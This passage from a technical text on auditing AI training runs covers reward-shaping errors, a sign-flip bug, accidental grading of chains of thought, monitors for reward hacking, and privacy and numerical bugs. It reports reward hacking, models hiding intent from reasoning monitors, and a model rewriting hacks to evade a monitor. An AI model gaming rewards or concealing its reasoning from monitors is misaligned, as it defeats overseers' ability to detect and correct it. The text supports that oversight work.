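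A programmer might instead give no bonus on the last move. Grześ once recommended this, but later found that it only moves the problem back one step. If the agent reaches the two end states from situations with potentials of 0 and 0.5, the scores are again 1.0 and 1.3.

The same kind of residue appears when the bonus stops partway through an episode. Developers may want bonuses only early in training, when the agent needs the most help. If the code drops the bonus after move $k$, the bonuses up to that point add up to $\gamma^k\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0)$, and no later bonus cancels the first term. An agent in a situation with a potential of 0.5 at that moment keeps an extra $0.5\gamma^k$ in its score. Stopping between episodes leaves no residue. Earlier episodes have the complete sum, which shifts all scores from the same start equally, and later episodes have no bonus, so the best policy is the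 same before and after.

The harm from this mistake depends on how often it recurs. If the developer in the delegated run switches the bonus off once, in the middle of an update, at most 20 of the 200,000 episodes keep a residue. But if the code counts moves from the start of each episode and drops the bonus after the 50th, every episode longer than 50 moves has the fault, and the agent learns to be in a high-potential situation at move 50 even if this leads to a worse result. An instruction to "stop the bonus after 50 steps" could cause this error if the engineer who wrote it meant updates and the one who coded it took "steps" to mean moves.

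A safer way to stop the bonus is to keep applying the formula but set the potential to zero. The next move then earns $-\Phi(s_k)$, which withdraws the credit. Grześ notes that potentials can change during training under fairly mild conditions. The theorem also allows a simple audit, because the discounted bonuses in every complete episode must add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. In the example with two end states, they should add up to 0, but one path in the faulty version gives 0.5. A short program could check all 200,000 episodes from the log.

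Even adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes differ in length. In Brown and Young's maze, someone might add 0.2 to every reward to make the average positive. Reaching the object on the tenth move would then score 2.1 instead of 0.1, but wandering for all 200 moves would score 20. The same constant would not change the best policy for a language model that receives exactly one score per response.

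Bonuses need particular care when several agents learn together. Grześ notes that leftover potentials can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The debate guarantee also concerns an equilibrium, so adding progress bonuses to debate could train the debaters towards a different equilibrium that the theorem does not cover.

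### A reversed sign

In 2019 a bug at OpenAI reversed a reward completely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Their training program maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the continuation $y$ of a passage $x$. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\rho$, and $\pi$ is the model in training.

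If all of $R$ changes sign, the penalty becomes a reward for moving away, and the model will probably produce gibberish that anyone would notice. But when the researchers reorganised their code, they introduced a bug that affected the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest scores from the reward model while the penalty still kept its text natural. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

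A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because it would have guided the reversed run more reliably towards the worst text. Similarly, a theorem that training gets close to the best possible score would have guaranteed a result close to the worst one for that run.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. A labeller who saw the explicit text could then have halted the run. A developer can also test for a reversed sign before training by running a few pairs of texts through the complete reward code and checking that the better text scores higher. The pairs need to be clear-cut, because on ordinary sentiment comparisons with four options, the researchers agreed with their contracted labellers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ten obvious pairs would be enough, since a reversed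 sign affects every episode.

### Graders that could read the reasoning

More recent errors have affected only part of a run. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and researchers read this text for signs that a model intends to cheat. If a grader also reads it and lowers the score when the model admits to cheating, the model can score higher by cheating without admitting it. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative therefore specify that the reward may depend on the model's actions and answers, but not on its chain of thought.

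In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule while training some of its Claude models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes were all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reward code included models that predict human preferences. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

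*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error of this kind in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed the model's reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The paper also discusses an older model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was visible to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. If so, the specification for Opus 4 was unclear, and even a perfect audit of the run would have had no rule to check it against.

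OpenAI found similar errors in 2026 after building a system that searches for them automatically. The fullest press account cited here, from the Mexican news site SDP Noticias, lists three kinds of error.

One grader rewarded useful responses, another penalised unnecessary requests for confirmation, and a third penalised the model when text planted by an outsider redirected it. The errors affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5.

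Accounts differ on the share of episodes affected. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which discusses OpenAI's evidence, gives 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. SDP Noticias gives under 0.6% for that model and under 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, so one of the two may have attached a figure to the wrong model. Redwood also found it unclear whether the percentages refer to all of the reinforcement learning or only part of it.

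### Whether the grading did harm

OpenAI concluded that the errors probably had no substantial effect on how well people can monitor the models through their reasoning. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. A score for how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

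Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the errors had caused him. His remaining doubts are about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two graders that cannot read the reasoning but have slightly different instructions might give different scores 3% of the time, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from access to the reasoning. Redwood suggests that such a run might involve ten trillion tokens. If access changed 1% of the scores in 1.5% of the episodes, the model would have processed about 1.5 billion tokens in episodes whose scores had changed. The reviewer thought this was plausibly more than in almost any published experiment on how fast training on such scores makes reasoning less informative.

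He also described a harmful effect that would not show up in the monitoring score. In his example, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. With 1.5% of episodes affected, that is 0.0015% of all episodes, or 3 of the 200,000 in the delegated run. (The review gives a share ten times as large, which looks like a mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning stayed informative in every other way. People could probably still catch it acting harmfully by reading its reasoning, but they would have lost early evidence about its goals. The reviewer put the chance that the errors suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

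OpenAI's researchers also ran experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning. Nearly all of these involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but grading might affect rare admissions of bad intentions differently. Redwood's assessment also relies partly on trust in OpenAI, which did not publish all the evidence behind its statements.

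Anthropic does not know whether the grading error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where models must complete a side task without revealing it, the success rate among attempts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The test cannot show whether the error contributed to this rise, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors.

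Both companies may have missed the main cause of uninformative reasoning. Training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and models often learn from text written by earlier models, so they can pick up habits of concealment from it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models are indirectly linked in this way to older models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, but that the accidental grading was not the main reason.

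The overall share of affected episodes can be misleading. Suppose two chains of thought lead to the same answer, but only one admits to a shortcut. A reward that ignores reasoning scores both the same. Now suppose a faulty grader gives an extra point to the one without the admission, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 0.1. If the fault affects a random 8% of episodes, the average advantage is 0.08 points, and the best policy multiplies the odds of leaving out the admission by $e^{0.08/0.1}$, or about 2.2. If the fault affects every episode in a task area that the model can recognise, the best policy multiplies the odds in that area by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000. Anthropic's error was concentrated in this way. Actual training may stop well short of the best policy, and the calculation does not show whether a habit learned in office work would carry over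 to other tasks.

### A reward that spread beyond its setting

Habits can carry over. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained the models with a reward for playing it well. This reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

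OpenAI applied the reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the rate per response was about 78 times as high as in other responses. Yet during training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Some of the model's responses then became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

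The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

An audit of the reward log would have found nothing wrong here, because the code applied the reward exactly where OpenAI intended. The problem was that a reward applied in only one setting can still affect the model's behaviour in others. Staff found the cause by comparing responses to the same task with and without the suspicious words and looking for a reward that consistently favoured one group. This method only works once somebody has noticed the habit. Mentions of goblins are conspicuous, but a subtler habit, such as a slight tendency to agree with users, could spread in the same way without attracting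 attention.

### Selection outside the reward

Developers often train several copies of a model and keep the best ones. This second form of selection may favour behaviour that the reward does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using an agent trained only on immediate reward ($\gamma = 0$). Such an agent should have no reason to influence its future circumstances, which can be a useful safety property. For example, a news recommender trained this way would gain nothing from making its readers more predictable.

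In their test, the agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect. But always defecting earns −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. Agents trained with an ordinary learning algorithm learned to defect, as intended.

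Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their settings. They did not change the reward. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. The selection step compares rewards at the end of each interval, when a habitual cooperator has 0 and a habitual defector has −0.5, so it tends to keep the cooperators.

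A learner can also fail the test without any selection. Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. While the agent mostly defects, its defections usually follow other defections, so it values defection at close to −0.5. While it mostly cooperates, it values cooperation at close to 0. The estimates mix the effect of the current choice with that of the previous one, so cooperation can look as good as defection.

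As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most cases, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed the readers' interests faster.

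The specification therefore has to include how the developer chooses between runs. Selection can also weaken a guarantee about a single run. If a theorem limits the chance of an unacceptable model to 1%, and the developer trains 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one is unacceptable can be as high as 18%. The developer will release an unacceptable model if it scores best on the measure used for selection. An auditor can't calculate the chance of this if the developer discards failed runs without recording them.

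### How many episodes to inspect

Many reward errors are visible to anyone who looks at what the reward code actually received. The calculation is the same as for rechecking labels: if a share $f$ of episodes contains an error, $n$ random samples reveal it with probability $1 - (1-f)^n$. For the shares reported at Anthropic and OpenAI, this gives:

| Share of episodes with the error | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
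|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.6% | 45% | about 500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research similarly concluded that a person who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught Anthropic's main error, provided they knew that the chain of thought should not be there. Redwood estimated that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person about two weeks. Checking before the run is harder, though, because the developer may not yet have a representative sample of the tasks.

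If a sample of 100 episodes contains no errors, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all episodes are faulty. In the delegated run, that could still mean almost 6,000 faulty episodes.

The smaller error would have been much harder to find in a simple random sample. An error in 0.01% of the delegated run affects 20 of the 200,000 episodes, and the developer would have to inspect nearly 28,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. The developer can inspect fewer if it knows where errors are likely. If all 20 are in the last 100 updates, they make up 1% of the 2,000 episodes there, and about 300 samples from that stage are enough. Redwood recommends extra checks on stages that strongly influence the final model, such as the end of training.

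Spreading the sample across updates also helps. If the error affects every episode in a single update, inspecting one episode from each of the 10,000 updates is certain to find it, while a random sample of the same size has about a 64% chance. To find errors in the code for particular tasks, the developer should instead sample from every task, including rare ones, because a task that supplies 0.01% of the episodes would hardly ever appear in a random sample.

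### Changing only the reasoning text

A program can test 30,000 long episodes, which are too many for anyone to read carefully. Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in a finished episode and running the reward code again. If the score changes by more than it would between two identical runs, the reward depends on the chain of thought.

The developer should also try replacement text that admits to cheating, because a grader that lowers the score only for such admissions may give the same score to two harmless chains of thought. The developer can then insert a unique string into the chain of thought and search for it in the grader's input. This shows whether the grader receives the reasoning, even if the score doesn't change.

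OpenAI's detector works in a related way. According to SDP Noticias, it uses regular expressions (search patterns for text) to find chains of thought in the reward process. This search takes so little compute that it can run on every episode. But it might miss reasoning that another program has summarised before passing it to the grader, though a change in the score could still reveal it.

Weak effects are hard to detect when the grader is itself a language model whose scores vary. Redwood Research considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If all these changes go in the same direction, the average shift is 0.01 points. If the difference between two scores for the same episode has a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting that shift with 95% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 130,000 pairs of scores.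 For a grader this noisy, it is much easier to show that it never receives the reasoning than to show that the reasoning has no effect on its scores.

### Monitoring for exploited rewards

A reward can also have flaws that only the model discovers. For example, a coding task might reward any program that passes a set of tests, and the model might find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic checks its training tasks for such flaws before a run and has fixed many, but it has not measured how many it misses. During training, a monitor reads episodes and flags suspicious behaviour.

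In a test described in the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic ran a key component of this monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. For about 90% of the hacks, the component raised flags often enough that a real run would have treated the hack as a severe problem. It also reliably detected all the tested datasets from research on emergent misalignment.

Several of the monitor's failures involved behaviour that would look like ordinary work. It did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task or looked for tasks with easy points. It also missed a case in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In another case, it classified an attempt to misuse a tool as merely inefficient. It did not flag one other hack because the instructions in that episode described the behaviour as permissible. Anthropic sometimes adds such instructions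 to keep a model that exploits a task from learning to misbehave more generally.

Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite episodes that the monitor had reliably caught so that they would be harder to detect. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor, but the result shows what could happen if a reward error made the monitor's verdict part of the score.

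The 90% figure is the share of hacks caught among those Anthropic thought to test, so it isn't the probability of catching an unknown one. It also applies to behaviour that looks wrong to a reader. If a grader wrongly had access to the chain of thought, the episode may still contain no misbehaviour, so a developer needs to inspect the inputs to the reward code even if the monitor reports nothing.

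## Checking the training code and its arithmetic

A bug in the training program can produce the wrong updates even when the labels and rewards are correct. Private training is the clearest example, because its guarantee sets an exact limit, $\varepsilon$, and an auditor can measure whether the program exceeds it.

### How to refute a privacy claim

An auditor chooses one record and trains many models, half with the record and half without it. A test then guesses, for each finished model, whether the record was in its training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that the test flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the record that it flags by mistake. The definition of differential privacy applies to every set of possible models, including the set that this test flags, so

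$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, a test with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01 proves that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 30$, or 3.4. If the developer claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, either the proof or the code is wrong. Even a crude test can disprove a claim this way. But a test that finds no leak does not confirm the claim, because a better test or a different record might find one.

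The auditor also has to allow for chance, which limits what a few runs can show. If the test is right every time, the auditor can be 95% confident only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.8 with 10 models of each kind, or at least 5.6 with 1,000 of each.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method on the published code for backpropagation clipping. The technique's creators claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art, with an accuracy of 98.9% on a standard set of handwritten digits. If that $\varepsilon$ were correct, any test would flag models trained with a given record at most about 1.23 times as often as models trained without it.

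The auditors added one mislabelled image of a digit to the data, with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. The loss on the image was below 2.64 for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, $\varepsilon$ had to be above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value. The auditors had chosen the image and the 2.64 threshold in preliminary runs and then discarded those models, since reusing them would have biased the result. They trained over 250,000 models in all, but calculated that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

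The error arose because the program averaged the loss over each batch, which divided every record's gradient by the batch size before clipping. The code set the noise as if this division came after clipping and further reduced each record's influence. With batches of 4,096, the noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. The creators accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other private-training programs.

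A developer who can run parts of the code separately can find such a bug with much less computation. If the developer sets every gradient in an update to zero, the output is pure noise, and a model with a million weights gives a million samples of it. These samples determine the standard deviation to within about 0.07%, so a $\sigma$ of 4.5 instead of 5 would be obvious after one update. The developer can then add one record with a huge gradient and measure how far the sum moves. The standard deviation of the noise divided by this distance should equal $\sigma$. For backpropagation clipping, this ratio would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

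These two approaches complement each other. Testing parts separately can miss a fault that occurs only in certain conditions, such as an incomplete last batch. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that an audit of the finished output can detect a violation whatever its cause, but doesn't show where in the code the fault lies. The paper proposes an intermediate method, a "privacy debugger" that developers could use while writing the software.

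Whether an audit detects an error also depends on its statistical method. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) deliberately used less noise than the claimed limit of $\varepsilon = 1.27$ required. Audits based directly on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ found no violation even when the true limit had risen to 2.17. An audit that used the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives did detect violations.

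Training even 1,000 models is impractical when one run takes weeks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a survey, describes recent attempts to audit with a single run. These methods typically insert many test records at once and guess which ones the program used. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, however, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) chose not to use them because the resulting bounds were too loose for this kind of training, even with a powerful attacker.

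### Code that shuffles when the proof samples

A program can clip correctly and add the right noise but still violate its privacy guarantee if it shuffles the records into equal batches when the proof assumes independent sampling. Equal batch sizes can reveal which batch contains a record. Suppose each batch has 20 records, every ordinary record adds 1 to the batch's sum, and the record under attack adds −1. Ordinary batches then sum to 20, while the batch with the attacked record sums to 18, or to 19 if that record is blanked out. When there is little noise, an observer can find the unusual batch and then only has to distinguish 18 from 19, so shuffling adds almost no privacy. Under independent sampling, batch sizes vary, so a sum of 19 might come from a slightly smaller batch of ordinary records.

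Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the difference for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$:

| Noise | $\varepsilon$ with independent sampling | $\varepsilon$ with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| $\sigma = 1.3$ | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, the stated limit on the probability ratio is about 7, but the real one is about 60,000. A program that never shuffled would have an $\varepsilon$ of 10.997, so shuffling adds practically no protection. The gap reverses for sufficiently large $\varepsilon$, where shuffling gives a smaller $\delta$ than independent sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the comparison to several passes through the data and again found substantial gaps.

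These calculations assume worst-case data and an observer who sees every noisy sum. Annamalai and colleagues measured the leak in models they had trained and found it was up to four times the claimed $\varepsilon$. In one test with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An audit gives only a lower limit on the leak, so the second result doesn't prove that larger batches are safe. They note that many gaps appeared only with small batches and fairly strong attackers.

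Small variations in shuffling made the leak worse. Some programs form the batches first and then shuffle only their order, while others shuffle only part of the data at a time. With a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the measured values were 1.00 for the first variation and 0.29 for the second. Annamalai and colleagues found these variations in 2.6% of the public repositories of non-private training code they examined. A developer who adds clipping and noise to an existing program could easily inherit one of them.

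Software libraries leave users much of the responsibility for matching the sampling method to the privacy calculation. Most implementations that Chua, Ghazi and colleagues surveyed in 2024 shuffled the data. Opacus, a library for the PyTorch framework, was a rare exception that offered independent sampling as an option. TensorFlow Privacy had a function that calculated $\varepsilon$, and its report included a reminder that the result assumed independent sampling. Independent sampling is inconvenient because it needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of different sizes, which slow down modern chips. *Scalable DP-SGD* presents a practical way to do it with massively parallel computation. Developers should still check which method their installed version uses, because the reminder doesn't change how the program forms its batches.

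### Errors that raise no alarm

Most training bugs don't violate a known limit such as $\varepsilon$, so an audit has nothing to compare them with. If the program doesn't crash, the developer may notice only a slightly worse model, or nothing at all.

In *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 such silent errors, mostly from bug reports for popular libraries. About a third arose in users' code, another third in the training frameworks, and most of the rest in mathematical routines, hardware and drivers, and compilers. One program did not clear old gradients before computing new ones. Another resized its images to 1,024 pixels on each side instead of 224.

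One of the errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained on 384 GPUs over three and a half months in 2022. The model was too big for one GPU, so the program split most layers across several. Some small layers remained whole, and each GPU had its own copy of them, which should have stayed identical. The program limited the size of gradients to keep training stable, but because of a bug, only the first GPU applied this limit to the small layers. The copies therefore received different updates and diverged.

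Loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for 10 days. The developers found it while investigating a different error, and repairing it took at least nine more days. Until the differing copies were merged, there was no single set of weights for a theorem to apply to. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging the copies into one file raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

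Jiang and colleagues built a system called TrainCheck to catch such errors early. It first records healthy training runs, such as the official examples that come with a library. The record includes which functions the program called, in what order, and how the model's weights changed. It then looks in this record for rules of five general types. For instance, two variables may always be equal, one function may always follow another, or calling a function may always change the weights.

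To find the rule for the BLOOM error, TrainCheck starts with the guess that any two sets of weights are equal. In the record, 38 pairs differ for every pair that matches. TrainCheck then searches for conditions that separate the matching pairs from the rest, and discards the guess if it finds none. Here it finds that weights are equal if they have the same name, are on different GPUs and do not belong to a divided layer. A method that kept only guesses that usually hold would have missed this rule. TrainCheck needed only two GPUs to learn the rule, which applies to a run on hundreds.

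During the real run, TrainCheck records only the data required to check its rules. This usually slows training by less than 2%, although one toy example took 1.6 times as long. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 20 real errors they had reproduced, six of them from their original collection. It caught 18, each within one training step of when the error first took effect. Three kinds of detector that monitor loss, accuracy and similar signals together caught two of the errors, and a tool that checks the shapes of data arrays caught one. TrainCheck also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs.

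Both misses matter for a training guarantee. In one, the program miscounted its steps and stopped too early, although every step it took was correct. In the other, training ran correctly, but the function that saves the model corrupted part of its state. A developer can check for both with simple tests. The first test compares the number of completed steps with the specification, and the second loads the saved file and checks that it gives the same outputs as the model in memory.

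TrainCheck's false alarms are manageable but require some work. When it learned rules from five or six example programs, fewer than 2% of the rules produced false alarms on other programs of the same type. In one investigation, it reported 100 violations, about half of them irrelevant. Most of the irrelevant ones concerned features of the example program that the user's program did not need to share.

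TrainCheck learns its rules from what working programs usually do, which may differ from what a proof requires. If all the example programs shuffle their data, it will not learn a rule against shuffling, even if the proof needs one. It also stores only fingerprints of the weights, which show whether two arrays are equal but not how large their values are, so it would probably miss noise that is 4,096 times too small. The developer therefore has to add rules for the theorem's premises by hand. In the delegated run, one rule could require all copies of the weights to match after every update, and another could require exactly 20 episodes per update.

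### Why the same code gives different numbers

Even a program without bugs may produce slightly different results on different machines, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many training programs use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Any number in between is rounded to one or the other.

Because of rounding, the order in which a program adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in BF16. If it starts with 1 + 0.003, the result rounds back to 1, and adding the second 0.003 gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. Chips often keep more digits during a long addition, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

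A GPU adds thousands of numbers by dividing them into groups and combining the results. Different chips and libraries divide the work differently. With some settings, the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, so the same machine can give different answers for the same input. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes how a routine that always gives the same answer for the same batch may group the numbers differently when the batch size changes. The probability of a word in one response can therefore depend on how many other responses the machine is processing at the same time.

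The differences can be especially large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only the few subnetworks with the highest scores. If two scores are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which subnetwork is chosen, and a different subnetwork may give a very different result. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that most differences in such models were close to zero but a few were very large, and that differing choices of subnetwork were a major reason for the large ones.

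The growth bounds given earlier apply to these small differences. The differences also make it harder to check a provider's work by repeating it on other hardware. In reinforcement learning, rounding causes a more immediate problem.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Developers usually train language models with two programs that load the same weights. The generator writes the responses as fast as possible, and the trainer computes the gradients. After the text $h$, the generator gives the next token $y$ the probability $q(y \mid h)$, and the trainer gives it the probability $p(y \mid h)$. The basic proof that reinforcement learning improves the expected reward assumes that the responses come from $p$, but they come from $q$.

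This mismatch creates a false learning signal. Suppose there are only two possible words, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the generator chooses A 60% of the time. Each A pushes the trainer's score for A up by 0.5 units, and each B pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

so training favours A even though it is no better than B. If both words earned −1 instead, training would favour B. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general effect. Where the text so far is likely to lead to a good result, the error pulls the trainer towards the generator's habits, and where it is likely to lead to a bad one, it pushes the trainer away from them.

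The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the probability ratio

$$w = \frac{p(y \mid h)}{q(y \mid h)}$$

In the example, $w$ is $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$ for A and $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$ for B, and the average push becomes exactly zero. The correct ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, which can be very large. If the trainer gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the generator does, the product is about 21,000, and the response would outweigh all the others in its batch. Developers therefore cap the ratio, which brings back part of the false signal.

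The PPO algorithm compares the trainer's current probability with its earlier one, and uses the ratio to stop a single batch from changing the model too much. *QaRL* (2026) points out that this change in the trainer is separate from the disagreement between trainer and generator, so PPO's limit doesn't correct that disagreement.

To measure how much harm the mismatch does, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces a generator called VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to solve math problems, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used generator, keeping everything else the same.

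The run with vLLM improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. Since the runs differed only in the generator, rounding and similar details were enough to cause the vLLM run's deterioration.

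The usual warning signs of a failing training run can appear late. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When vLLM generated the responses and the update used the trainer's own probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. During the early decline, common measures of how far the model had moved looked nearly the same as in the healthy run. Using the generator's recorded probabilities instead avoided a complete collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

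The paper suggests that the second failure happens because some of the improvements the trainer makes to its own probabilities don't carry over to the generator. In the first 10 steps of a related test, 17.3% of tokens became more likely when the reward should have made them less likely, or the reverse, compared with none under VeXact. Capping the ratios and rejecting responses with too much total mismatch together came close to VeXact's results, but the researchers note that it is hard to know where to set the limits without an exact reference.

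### Corrections depend on the cause

Numerical differences aren't the only reason that $p$ and $q$ diverge. To save time, many developers let the generator continue with old weights while the trainer moves on. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by asking the trainer to calculate the token's probability with the generator's old weights, $p_{\text{old}}$:

$$\ln \frac{p}{q} = \underbrace{\ln \frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{outdated weights}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

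In their experiments, the numerical part stayed roughly constant during training. The part from outdated weights grew, because each biased update moved the trainer further from the generator and made the next update more biased.

They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date generator at normal precision. The table shows the accuracy after training with a generator that used a coarser 8-bit format, one that kept its original weights throughout, and one that did both. Centring subtracts the average false push (the 0.1 in the two-word example) from every update.

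| Correction | Coarser numbers | Outdated weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Capped ratio and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

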